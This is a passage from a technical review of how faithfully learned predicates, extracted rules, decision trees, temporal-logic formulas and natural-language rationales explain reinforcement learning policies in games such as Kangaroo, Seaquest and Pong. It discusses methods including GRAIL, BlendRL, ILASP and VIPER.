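Each learned valuation function is a small neural network whose two inputs are the horizontal and vertical distances between the player and the object, as fractions of the screen's width and height. The network has about 2,300 weights, so nobody can tell what "left of" means by reading them. But because there are only two inputs, a heat map can show the output for every possible position, which isn't possible for a network that takes a whole image.

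Because rewards are rare, GRAIL also uses a language model's guess. Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o gets a description of the game and the predicate, and writes a Python function, the proxy g, that approximates the predicate. During training, GRAIL compares v with g on a grid of 49 × 49 positions. The alignment loss is the average, over all positions and predicates, of

−g · ln v − (1 − g) · ln(1 − v).

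Where the proxy gives 1, a learned value of 0.9 adds a loss of 0.11 and a learned value of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training minimizes the sum

L = L_RL + (1 − a · t/T) · c · L_align,

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, c is the strength of the alignment, t is the current training step out of T, and a determines how much the alignment fades. With c = 0.3 and a = 1, the alignment loss has a weight of 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end. This gradual fading is called annealing. It lets the proxy guide the early steps and leaves the final adjustments to reward.

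GRAIL trains in two stages because the agent can't learn which rules are useful until it has learned what their predicates mean, and it learns those meanings only through the rules. In the first stage, the rules alone choose the actions for 10 million steps, with fixed weights and in a game without enemies. The agent gets a reward only for the main goal, such as reaching the child or rescuing six divers. The second stage freezes the predicates in the action rules, brings back the enemies and, for another 60 million steps, trains a neural network to share control with the rules.

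### When reward corrects a wrong meaning

With the rules Shindo and colleagues used, reward would tend to correct an agent that swapped the meanings of "left" and "right". They say that nothing in the learning process prevents such a swap, and they justify the alignment loss partly by this danger. One rule sends the player right if it is left of a ladder, and another sends it left if it is right of a ladder. Suppose the player is to the left of the only ladder and can go only left or right. With the correct meanings, "right" has a value of 1 and "left" a value of 0, so the softmax gives "right" a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%. With the meanings swapped, that probability is 27%. The player then tends to walk away from the ladder and earns less reward, so training tends to reverse the swap.

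This works because the rules tie each predicate to a particular action. If training could also change the rules, it might swap the predicates' meanings and the rules together, producing rules such as "go right if right of the ladder". The probability of going right would again be 73%, and the policy would be the same in every state. Training on reward could never correct the mistake, but every explanation would have left and right reversed. Reward also can't correct swapped meanings if the rules treat both sides alike, for instance if the agent should jump whether an enemy is on its left or its right. An agent that never reaches the goal earns no reward with either meaning, so it has nothing to learn from. The proxy can help in all of these cases because it fixes the predicates' meanings independently of the reward.

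In the experiments, agents instead confused one ladder with another. Kangaroo has three ladders, and the rule for climbing applies if the player is on any of them. In an example from Rößler, the ladders are at offsets of (0, 100), (100, 50) and (0, 0) from the player, who is therefore on the third. If climbing turns out well, training should raise the value of `on_ladder` at (0, 0), but raising it at (0, 100) would make climbing just as likely. To rule that out, the agent needs to encounter states where a ladder is at (0, 100) and the player isn't on any ladder. Since the ladders in Kangaroo never move, the agent may not encounter a wide enough variety of states.

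The smooth maximum that combines the ladders makes this worse. With Rößler's smoothing constant of 0.01, if two ladders have values of 0.30 and 0.25, more than 99% of a correction goes to the one with 0.30. An early mistake about which ladder matters therefore tends to grow.

Rößler trained three Kangaroo agents without the alignment loss. They reached the child from the upper floor or, in one case, the middle floor, but none learned the intended meanings. Their versions of `on_ladder` referred to the wrong ladder, for instance one two floors higher, or one on the next floor up and on the other side of the screen. From the explanation "it climbed because it was on the ladder", a reader would correctly predict these agents' successful climbs but be wrong about which ladder the agents were responding to. In Seaquest, agents learned mostly sensible meanings without any alignment. Rößler hypothesizes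 that this is because the player moves freely there and the number of divers varies, so the agent sees many more arrangements.

### What "left of" came to mean

With the alignment loss, the heat maps for Kangaroo show horizontal bands along each platform, so `left_of_ladder` came to mean "left of the ladder and on the same floor". Both proxies were less accurate. GPT-4o's covered the width of the floor but was too narrow vertically, and Claude's stopped applying too close to the ladder. In Skiing, the learned region extends diagonally above the flag. The skier moves down the screen and has to steer before reaching the gate, so "left of the flag" came to mean something like "left of the flag and not yet level with it".

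The table gives average returns in the first stage, without enemies. BlendRL's own functions serve as the expert-written standard.

| Source of the predicates' meanings | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| BlendRL's own functions | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o's proxies, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's proxies, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Learned with GPT-4o's proxies | 3,540 | 874 |
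| Learned with Claude's proxies | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither reward nor proxies were enough alone. In Seaquest, reward alone did about as well as the full method. In Skiing, the differences were small, and with GPT-4o the learned predicates did slightly worse than the unchanged proxies (−5,253 against −5,171).

Neither high returns nor a low alignment loss guarantees that the predicates mean the right thing. In Kangaroo, agents reached more goals as their predicates moved away from the proxies. Shindo and colleagues therefore judged the meanings by looking at heat maps, and the main ones for Kangaroo come from the best-performing run. Other maps show clear errors. In some, `left_of_ladder` responds to a ladder on a different platform, and in others, `on_ladder` scores the top floor higher even for a ladder further down, probably because reaching the top brings a large reward. These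 errors typically occurred when the alignment was too weak.

A predicate's value can also reflect something unrelated to its name. In Seaquest, the agent trained with Claude's proxies had lower values for being left of a diver than for being right of one. Because the rules' weights were fixed, this difference acted as a preference, and an agent between two divers tended to go for the one on its left. The value of `left_of_diver` therefore partly reflected how strongly the agent should favour going right. Rößler credits this decisiveness with a return about 14% above that of BlendRL's functions, but is unsure whether the agent learned it from reward or inherited the low values from Claude's proxy. The advantage is doubtful, because the later GRAIL paper reports a score for BlendRL's functions high enough to remove it.

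### Purposes in the names

NUDGE allows several action predicates for one game action, such as right⁽¹⁾ and right⁽²⁾, so that each can stand for a different reason. It merges them into a single value before choosing, and the game receives only "right". BlendRL's rules for Seaquest include `up_air`, which applies when oxygen is low, and `up_rescue`, which applies when all six divers are on board. Their weights are 0.21 and 0.22. If both apply and the submarine rises, nothing in the computation determines whether it rose for air or to deliver the divers.

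People supply these purposes. Shindo and colleagues had GPT-4o write BlendRL's rules from English instructions and examples from a NUDGE agent. They had added English readings to the examples. According to one reading, the player should go right to the door if it has the key and is to the left of the door. But the rule printed beneath it has the condition `on_right(Player, Door)`, which is also the condition for going left to the door. The English makes sense, so someone who read only the English would not notice the mistake in the rule.

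In GRAIL, a stated purpose can affect the agent. Rößler's prompt for `left_of_ladder` mentions that the player should be able to "go right to reach the ladder", which may influence the proxy and, through it, the meaning the agent learns. Even if the purpose affects training in this way, the agent doesn't check it when choosing an action.

Rules can also use different names for behaviours that were trained in the same way. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to choose among options, which are small policies for subtasks. For Seaquest, the rules distinguish getting air from delivering a diver, but the appendix lists a single training setup for both, with a reward for being at the surface. Shooting an enemy and waiting in a lane also share a setup, with a reward for each enemy shot and a penalty for moving up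 or down.

### When a network shares the decision

Rules can work poorly for tasks that need quick, precise movements, such as dodging a coconut or lining up a shot. BlendRL was designed to use rules for finding a way through the game and a neural network for the rest. The next table compares it with NUDGE, which uses only rules, and a PPO agent, which uses only a network. The lower three rows come from Ye and colleagues, who retrained all three kinds of agent.

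| Game | Scores from | Rules only | Network only | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | Shindo and colleagues | 3,058 | 790 | 12,619 |
| Seaquest | Shindo and colleagues | 64 | 837 | 4,204 |
| Donkey Kong | Shindo and colleagues | 122 | 2,080 | 3,541 |
| Kangaroo | Ye and colleagues | 404 | 14,592 | 1,482 |
| Seaquest | Ye and colleagues | 63 | 3,247 | 117 |
| Donkey Kong | Ye and colleagues | 21 | 4,536 | 85 |

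The rules alone did badly in Seaquest and Donkey Kong in both sets of runs. In Seaquest they did worse than random play, which scores about 216. These results aren't a fair measure of what rules can achieve, because Shindo and colleagues deliberately didn't tell GPT-4o that the player can punch monkeys, shoot enemies or jump over barrels. They wanted to see whether the network would make up for the missing concepts. NUDGE used the same rules, so it had no rule for fighting. The benefit of mixing rules with a network is also uncertain, since BlendRL beat the network alone in all three games in the original runs but lost to it in all three when Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison.

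BlendRL computes the probability of each action as

policy = β × neural + (1 − β) × logic,

where β is the network's share of control, between 0 and 1. A second set of rules determines β. In Kangaroo, for example, a nearby monkey or coconut shifts control to the network, and an empty surrounding shifts it to the action rules.

Suppose that β is 0.8, the rules prefer "right" and the network prefers "up":

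| Action | Logic | Network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| up | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 |

The agent will probably go up: that action has a probability of 0.76, of which 0.72 comes from the network. An explanation taken from the rules might say that there is a ladder to the right, which is a reason for the less likely action. If the agent does draw "right", the rules supply 0.16 of its 0.24 probability, so the ladder is a reasonable, though incomplete, explanation.

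The network can determine which action is most likely even when β is below 0.5. In this example, "up" overtakes "right" once β exceeds 0.43, because the network's preference is stronger than the rules'. The rules' preferences can be very weak. The published weights for BlendRL's action rules in Seaquest are all between 0.21 and 0.24. If one rule with a weight of 0.22 fully applies and there are four actions to choose from, the softmax described in the paper gives the supported action a probability of 29% and the other three 24% each. If the network gives 90% to one of those three, a β of 0.07 is enough to make that action the most likely.

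Training also encourages shared control with a bonus of −β ln β − (1 − β) ln(1 − β), which is largest when β is 0.5 and zero when either policy has full control. Shindo and colleagues added it so that the agent would keep using both policies. They mention that β could instead act as a switch, giving full control to the network above 0.5 and to the rules otherwise. That would make explanations simpler, because only one policy would choose each action.

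The network's share of control in Seaquest grows during training. At first the agent meets few enemies and relies mainly on the rules to collect divers. As it improves, it reaches parts of the game with many more enemies and relies more on the network to shoot them, so its action rules explain less of what it does. In the trained weights that divide control between the two, a nearby enemy favours the network with a weight of 0.98, while low oxygen favours the rules with a weight of only 0.02. The action rules include a sensible one for surfacing when oxygen is low, but that rule may have little effect when an enemy is near.

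Shindo and colleagues state that BlendRL can generate faithful explanations, but their evidence consists of examples. They compute which facts affect the logic policy and which parts of the image affect the network, then merge the two results using β. The examples look sensible, but nobody edited a state to check that the highlighted objects made a difference. The paper's case study also shows that when the network is in control, the logical explanation may leave out a monkey right next to the player, even though the monkey is crucial to the action.

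Merging the two explanations with β still leaves something out, because an object can also change β. For a small change in the state, the change in an action's probability is approximately

β × (change in neural) + (1 − β) × (change in logic) + (neural − logic) × (change in β).

The merged explanation covers the first two terms but not the third. Suppose that in the example the monkey moves away a little, so that β falls from 0.8 to 0.7 while each policy's action probabilities stay the same. The probability of "up" drops from 0.76 to 0.69, but the merged explanation doesn't attribute this drop to the monkey. A reader could still find the connection in the rules that determine β, so a complete explanation should include those rules too.

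GRAIL's second stage shows that the rules can lose most of their control over the agent. In the full version of Kangaroo, the agent trained with Claude's proxies had a higher return than BlendRL (8,155 against 5,925) but reached the child only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL. In Seaquest, BlendRL never rescued all the divers, while the GRAIL agent trained with GPT-4o's proxies did so about once per episode. The GRAIL paper attributes these rescues to the learned concepts. Rößler's thesis, which reports the same results, concludes instead that the agents largely ignored their logic policy, which therefore contributed little. The thesis has better evidence because it includes the weights. In Kangaroo, the weight for giving the network control near a monkey was 1.00, and the weight for giving the rules control when nothing was around was 0.01.

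The learned meaning of `close_by_monkey` had also changed, so that it applied even to a monkey one floor above, which can't attack the player. The agent had learned to wait at the far right of the screen and punch each monkey as it climbed down, and the broader meaning kept the network in control while the agent waited. The explanation "the network took over because a monkey was close by" would wrongly suggest an emergency.

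### Rules that act only during training

Ye and colleagues use rules only during pretraining. The rules choose among the options and share control with a neural network that learns alongside them, much as in BlendRL. They then keep only the network and continue training it on the ordinary game. The final policy runs faster because it doesn't need the rules or a list of objects.

With this pretraining, a PPO network scored 131,842 in Kangaroo and 216,793 in Donkey Kong, compared with 14,592 and 4,536 without it. The Donkey Kong score varied widely, with a standard deviation of 125,655. The pretraining also changed what agents did. In Kangaroo, networks without it never reached the second floor, because they stayed in a corner and collected points by fighting. For two other learning algorithms, DQN and C51, Ye and colleagues used the rules to collect experience and trained networks on it. These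 networks reached the fourth floor in every test, while the rules alone reached it in only 30% of tests.

So the networks did not simply copy the rules, or they would have failed as often. Ye and colleagues describe the pretraining as embedding logic in the network, but higher scores and more climbing don't show that its actions depend on the same conditions. In Dretske's terms, the rules are a structuring cause, part of the history that made the network respond as it does. They may still describe its behaviour well, but this now needs testing, as it would for any neural network. One pretraining rule for Donkey Kong is to climb if nothing is around. To find out whether the final network still depends on that condition, someone would have to put a barrel next to the player and see whether the player stops climbing.

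## How well do rules extracted from a neural policy describe it?

Researchers can also extract rules from a network that was trained without them. They record the network's actions in many states, then search for rules that would have chosen the same actions. Unlike in NUDGE, the network still controls the agent, so the rules are a surrogate for it.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules in this way and defines four metrics for judging them. It uses three simulated tasks. In Intersection, a car has to cross a junction without hitting other traffic. In RWARE, two robots fetch requested shelves in a warehouse. In Simple Adversary, two agents defend one of two landmarks against a third agent, which doesn't know which one they are defending.

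### From recorded actions to rules

The car in Intersection observes the position, velocity and heading of up to fifteen vehicles, and can slow down, speed up or keep its speed. A person has to choose the predicates before any rules can be learned about the car. Veronese and colleagues chose predicates for whether another vehicle is nearer or farther than some distance, whether it is in the same lane, directly in front or crossing the junction, and whether the car itself is crossing.

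Each recorded state and action then becomes an example. Suppose the car slows down while vehicle 3 crosses the junction at a distance of 12. The example contains the facts that hold at that moment, the action the rules should derive (slower) and the actions they should not derive (idle and faster). The program ILASP searches the possible rules for the shortest set that fits the examples. For the trained car, it found rules that base the speed mainly on the distance to crossing vehicles and support speeding up only if no other vehicle is in the way.

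One of the rules for a warehouse robot is

`forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1)`

The semicolons mean "and", so the rule supports moving forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

### What the metrics measure

The first metric, the activation rate, measures how often the rules derived an action when the agent performed it. Statisticians call this recall. It does not account for states in which the rules derived the action but the agent did something else.

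Suppose a recording has 1,000 states and the car accelerates in 100 of them. A rule for accelerating fires, meaning that its conditions hold, in 90 of those states and in 200 states where the car does something else. The table compares this rule with one that always fires and one that never does.

| Measure | The rule | Always fires | Never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of the accelerations that the rule predicts | 90/100 = 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
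| Precision: share of the rule's predictions that are right | 90/290 = 0.31 | 0.10 | undefined |
| Agreement: share of all states where rule and car match | 790/1,000 = 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The rule has a high activation rate, 0.90, but more than two thirds of its predictions are wrong. A rule with no conditions would have a perfect activation rate. Agreement, the usual measure of fidelity, can also mislead, because a rule that never predicts a rare action still scores well.

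The excluded actions in ILASP's examples discourage rules that fire too often, but the activation rate doesn't measure how well this works. The published RWARE rules overlap in places. For example, if a robot is carrying nothing and one requested shelf is a cell to the north while another is two cells to the south, one rule supports going forward and another supports turning left. Either action would count as a success.

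Feature coverage is the share of all rule conditions that use a given predicate. It counts each mention equally, no matter how often the rule containing it fires.

The other two metrics compare two rule sets, for example from different agents or from different stages of training. Both have the form

distance = 1 − (number of shared items) / (number of distinct items).

For syntactic distance, the items are the sets of conditions that lead to a given action. If two agents each have two rules for "forward" and share one of them, the distance is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Two rules that differ only in whether a threshold is 2 or 3 count as completely different. For semantic distance, the items are the actions that the rules derive in a given state. If one rule set derives "forward" and "left" and the other only "forward", the distance in that state is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The final figure is the average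 over many states. Two rule sets can therefore look quite different and still have a semantic distance of 0.

### What the rules captured

In Intersection, the activation rate was high for slowing down and speeding up but lower for keeping the same speed. Veronese and colleagues suggest that the car keeps its speed in too many different circumstances for a few rules to cover, since holding a low speed is quite different from holding a high one. But they built their predicates from positions alone, although the car also observes velocities, so the rules couldn't have distinguished low speeds from high ones even if the network did.

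Most of the conditions in the Intersection rules concerned distances and crossing vehicles, while being in the same lane or directly in front hardly appeared. The paper takes this as a sign that the last two are almost unnecessary for representing the policy. But a vehicle directly in front is often also close, and a search for the shortest rule set tends to keep only one of two overlapping predicates. A feature's rarity in the rules therefore doesn't show that the network ignores it.

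In RWARE, the overall activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Veronese and colleagues conclude that the explanations became more accurate. Recall did improve, but 30% is still low. If the rate is an average over the four actions, guessing an action at random in every state would score 25%. (The printed definition is a sum, which could exceed 100%.) The rules could still be right most of the time when they apply, but checking that would require measuring precision.

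Most of the increase came from loading and unloading shelves, while the rates for moving and turning stayed almost constant. The paper attributes this to movements being interchangeable, since a robot can turn right by turning left three times. The predicates may also contribute, because they leave out which way the robot is facing. If "north" is a compass direction, going forward takes a robot toward a shelf to its north when it faces north and away from the shelf when it faces south, and the rules can't distinguish the two cases. If "north" means "straight ahead", this problem doesn't arise.

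Veronese and colleagues also tested the rules on recordings from harder warehouses. The activation rates fell, especially in larger warehouses, but the rate for loading stayed high. They also randomly changed details in the recorded facts. The activation rate fell most when they changed what the robot was carrying or which shelves were requested, and least when they changed the other robot's position. This shows which facts the rules depend on to match the recordings. The test differs from state editing because they did not run the network again on the changed states.

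In Simple Adversary, the activation rates for the attacker's up and down moves fell to zero during training. By then the attacker rarely moved vertically, so a short rule set could leave out those moves and lose little. Such a rule set works as a summary of typical behaviour, but the rare actions it omits may be the ones a reader most needs to know about.

The comparisons between agents are harder to interpret. During training, the two warehouse robots' rules became semantically more similar, except those for turning right, but their syntactic distance hardly fell. In Simple Adversary, the two defenders share a goal, yet their rules differed from each other nearly as much as from the attacker's. Veronese and colleagues think the defenders had probably divided the work, each covering a different landmark. That is plausible, but some of the difference could come from the extraction. Extracting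 rules twice from the same defender, using different recordings, would show how much the rules vary for that reason.

### Decision trees and return

A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of tests to a state, such as whether the ball is above a certain height. Each path through the tree works like a rule. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an influential method for extracting such trees from neural networks.

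A tree fitted only to recordings of the network playing makes mistakes that lead it into states the network never visited, for which it has no examples. VIPER therefore runs the tree in the game, labels each state it reaches with the action the network would have taken, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times (80 for the Atari game Pong).

VIPER also concentrates on states where the choice matters. It samples each state in proportion to

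V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the return the network can expect from state s and min Q(s, a) is the return if it first takes the worst possible action. With invented numbers, if the ball is far away, the two might be 20 and 19.9, a difference of 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, they might be 20 and 19, so VIPER would sample this state ten times as often.

The resulting tree for Pong had 769 nodes and won every point, as the network did. A tree fitted without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to play as well. Bastani and colleagues report the trees' returns but not how often the trees agreed with the networks, because they wanted a good controller that they could verify.

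They also prove that agreement with the best policy can be a poor predictor of return. In their example, the best policy walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a reward. Over 99 steps, a policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy only once, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, yet it finds another reward that is nearly as large.

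*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) found a similar mismatch in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. A decision tree agreed with one network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression, a simpler model, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a replacement for the network, but fidelity should come first when explaining it, because a surrogate that earns almost twice as much as the network clearly behaves differently.

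High agreement can also be trivial. In two Atari games, one of the tested networks took the same action throughout, so every surrogate matched it perfectly.

### Formulas about whole runs

Rules and trees describe one decision at a time, while temporal logic describes how a situation develops, using operators such as "eventually" and "always". *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026) uses it to describe the policies of simulated robots. Each formula combines a task that the robot eventually completes with a constraint that it always respects. Weights show how important each predicate is.

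To find a formula, the method uses 500 recorded runs of the trained policy and 500 of random movement. A small network, whose weights are the weights in the formula, is trained to tell the two groups apart, and its smallest weights are then removed step by step. For a robot that has to reach a goal while something chases it, seven of ten training runs produced the formula "the robot eventually reaches the goal and never touches the chaser."

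Across seven scenarios, the formulas classified between 87% and 99% of the runs correctly. These figures measure how well a formula distinguishes the policy from random movement, so they can't be compared with a tree's agreement. Two robots could take completely different routes to the goal and satisfy the same formula. In one scenario, Yuasa and colleagues replaced the random runs with runs made by always taking the policy's least likely action, and the results hardly changed. But those runs should also be easy to tell from competent behaviour, so comparing the policy with another good policy would be a harder test.

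### Agreement in familiar states

Farooq and Iqbal (2026) achieved much higher agreement in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They fitted trees to networks that steer a team of five simulated drones, and the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. An episode can last 200 steps, so a full-length episode would still have about four disagreements per drone.

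The effect of a disagreement between the trees and the networks depends on where it occurs. Most disagreements (68%) were in crowded areas, and only 7% were in states where a drone was close to hitting another. The trees therefore predicted safety well, giving a collision probability of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% for the networks. They were less accurate about whether the drones would capture all three targets, giving a probability of 43.8%, compared with 48.2% for the networks.

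Without this knowledge of where the disagreements are, 97.9% guarantees very little. Farooq and Iqbal prove that

network's risk ≤ tree's risk + (number of steps) × (rate of disagreement).

For collisions this gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. It is weak because it assumes that any disagreement could lead to a collision. Farooq and Iqbal's measurements are much more reassuring, but they apply only to drones that start in random positions. Farooq and Iqbal warn that starting the drones in a cluster or near the boundary could give different results.

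More generally, agreement is an average over the states someone chose to test. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) shows that the same surrogate can get different fidelity scores on different sets of test inputs, and recommends comparing each score with that of a reference predictor. In the example of the accelerating car, a natural reference is the rule that never fires, and the comparison would show that 79% agreement is unimpressive.

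Surrogates may also fail in the unusual situations where people most want an explanation. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) found that simplified versions of networks trained on tasks such as completing code matched the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on new ones. Sometimes only the original handled the new inputs correctly, and sometimes only the simplified version did. A tree or rule set fitted to a reinforcement learning agent's usual states could well have the same problem, though the networks in this study were not such agents.

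An explanation can omit rare events even if a predicate exists for them. In one of Yuasa and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. The formula left out the obstacle, probably because the arm rarely touched it in any of the recordings.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Yuasa and colleagues compared five ways of finding formulas for an agent that plays capture the flag. All five classified 94% or 95% of the runs correctly, but the formulas differed widely. Their own method most often found that the agent eventually reaches the opponent's flag, while another found only that at some point both players are outside the agent's territory. Classification accuracy gives no reason to prefer either formula.

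Even if the extracted rules matched every action a network takes, that would not show how the network computes those actions. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several networks on the same expert decisions, starting from different random weights. They used formal verification to select networks that visit the same states and take the same actions there, and found that gradient attribution still ranked the input features differently across these networks. ILASP would return the same rules for all of them, because it uses only states and actions. If the networks do rely on different features, the rules can't describe the computation of every network.

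*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a general problem of statistical inference, in which the data don't determine a unique explanation. One remedy it discusses is to restrict which explanations are acceptable, as ILASP does by preferring short rule sets. This makes the result easier to read and less arbitrary, but training doesn't make a network compute the shortest rules that fit its behaviour. The paper's other remedy is to intervene on the network, which can rule out explanations that merely fit the recordings.

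### Factors without a predicate

The GetOut agent described earlier walks towards a lamp hanging above the key. If the designers have a predicate for the key's position but none for the lamp's, ILASP cannot produce a rule about the lamp and will learn instead that the agent goes right when the key is on its right. On ordinary levels this rule could have perfect recall and precision, even though it is the wrong explanation.

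The inputs to VIPER's Pong tree describe the ball and the player's own paddle, but the network's input is the whole screen, including the opponent's paddle. The tree's perfect score shows that a player can win without using information about the opponent. The network may still respond to the opponent, but the tree cannot show this.

A low score can show that the vocabulary is inadequate. Farooq and Iqbal's trees agreed with the networks 78.2% of the time when their only inputs were the drones' raw observations. Adding features for distances and positions raised agreement to 89.4%, features for the drones' messages to 94.7%, and features for the task to 97.9%. But a high score doesn't show that the vocabulary is complete, because one feature can stand in for another, as the key does for the lamp.

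Taking the features from the network itself avoids having to choose a vocabulary. For Atari games, Qian and colleagues built decision trees from 16 numbers that a network computes from the image. One tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. This test may be closer to what the network responds to, but nobody knows what feature 13 means.

### What a good imitation is still good for

Many uses of an explanation arguably require only prediction. Someone who shares a warehouse with a robot mainly needs to know what it will do next, and a surrogate with high recall and precision in ordinary conditions can predict that, even if it doesn't reflect how the network chooses its actions.

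A surrogate can also make a policy's properties much easier to check. Farooq and Iqbal used their trees to check 18 properties, such as whether the collision probability stays below 1%, and the trees satisfied 16. These results apply only to the trees, so they also had to run the original networks for 10,000 episodes to see whether the results carried over.

*ORCAID* (2026) also uses extracted rules to find weaknesses in a policy. It mirrors the rules, so that a rule for one side of a symmetrical task also applies to the other, and makes the agent follow the mirrored rules. If the return goes up, the original policy was weak where those rules apply. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the rules describe the network's computation, because the test compares the returns directly.

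A surrogate may have faults that the network doesn't. Bastani and colleagues checked a 31-node tree for simplified Pong and found that it could miss the ball if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't make this mistake, but they couldn't tell whether it made others. They repaired the tree and proved that the new version never loses.

An agent that used the repaired tree instead of the network would have a verified policy, and its explanations would come from the rules that choose its actions. A tree can perform nearly as well as the network it was extracted from. For a simulated running robot, a tree extracted with VIPER scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. But that tree has 9,757 nodes, so a person could read only small parts of it.

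## How are natural-language explanations of a policy produced?

Only people who know the notation can read rules and trees, so many researchers have tried to explain policies in ordinary sentences. A sentence such as "The agent went right to get the key" might come from a statistical summary of the agent's behaviour, from recordings of people playing the same game, or from a language model given part of a decision tree. How closely the sentence reflects the policy depends on its source.

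### Templates

A template is a fixed sentence with gaps that software fills in. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) uses templates to answer questions such as when a robot takes a given action. The software observes the robot's control program and builds a model of which actions the robot takes in which states. Programmers supply predicates and an English phrase for each. The software then looks for a short logical formula that is true in the states where the robot takes the action and false elsewhere, and fills the template with the matching phrases.

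Suppose the GetOut agent jumps whenever an enemy is near, with or without the key, and never otherwise. The records give the formula "(near and key) or (near and no key)", which simplifies to "near". The answer would be "I jump when an enemy is near." This sentence adds nothing to the formula, so any error must come from the records, the predicates or the phrases. But the formula only summarizes behaviour, so it misses whatever extracted rules miss.

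A template can also report the result of an experiment on the policy. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) does this for behaviour trees, which are control programs that set the order in which a robot checks conditions and tries actions. To explain why the robot did A and not B, the software changes one variable at a time in a causal model of the tree and its surroundings, recomputes the outcome and keeps the changes that lead to B. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then larger combinations.

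In one example, a robot running a memory exercise ends the task instead of repeating a sequence of symbols. The explanation is that the user's frustration was 0.8, and at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence. This is a form of state editing, so if the causal model is right, it shows that the decision depended on frustration. The method needs a deterministic tree and a person who can describe how the robot's surroundings work.

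### Rationales learned from human players

In *Rationalization* (2018) and *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Upol Ehsan and colleagues asked people to play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river, and to say aloud why they made each move. They then trained an encoder-decoder network, a type then common in machine translation, to turn a game state and an action into the sort of sentence a player would say. When a reinforcement learning agent plays, the network writes a rationale for each of the agent's moves.

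The policy affects the rationale only through the action it chooses. If two agents move left in the same state, one to avoid a car and the other because it always moves left there, both get the same rationale. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged this, describing a rationale as the justification a person might give for the behaviour, not as an account of the agent's computation.

People rated the rationales on whether they inspired confidence, seemed human, justified the action adequately and were easy to understand. The generated rationales scored better than randomly chosen ones. This is good evidence that the network had learned to fit its sentences to the situation, but all four ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

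### Giving a language model a path through a tree

Large language models can write explanations without human-written examples for each game, but they need some information about the agent. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave the model a decision tree fitted to the agent's actions. They tested the method further in *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025).

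Their main task is a simulated search and rescue in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer can clear rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic can rescue them. The method fits one tree per agent, in much the same way as VIPER. To explain an action, the software follows the tree from its root to the leaf for the current state and turns each test on this path into an English phrase. The language model receives these phrases, the action, a description of the game and three examples of explanations written by a human expert.

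In one of these examples, the engineer moves east to room (1, 2) and the path contains 32 conditions. Most are negative, such as the engineer not being in room (3, 3). Only two indicate that rubble is present, in rooms (3, 4) and (2, 2). The expert explains that the engineer may be going east to reach room (2, 2) and remove the rubble there.

Like the expert, the language model has to select one condition out of 32 and add a purpose, and the path doesn't determine either choice. A condition can be on the path without affecting the action, because the test's other branch may also end in "east". Flipping each condition in turn and checking the tree's new action would show which conditions affect the tree's output, though not necessarily the policy's.

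The features on the decision tree's path may not matter to the agent. Zhang and colleagues fitted the tree only to imitate the agent, and they acknowledge that a decision tree does not model causes and that the explanations may not match the agent's actual decision process. Their prompt nevertheless describes these features as "directly related to why the agent chose its action".

The trees chose the same action as the agents 83% to 100% of the time in the rescue task, 78% in a version of Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, where an agent must find a particular object in a small grid. The software gives no explanation when the tree and the agent disagree. This avoids explaining an action with a path that leads to a different action, but it leaves about a quarter of the BabyAI agent's actions unexplained.

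### Did the explanations identify the agent's strategy?

The agents in these experiments were hand-written programs, not trained networks. That makes the results less informative about reinforcement learning, but it let Zhang and colleagues check explanations against a known strategy. "Rescue" agents clear rubble and help victims as soon as they find them, "search" agents explore every room first, and "fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore everything else.

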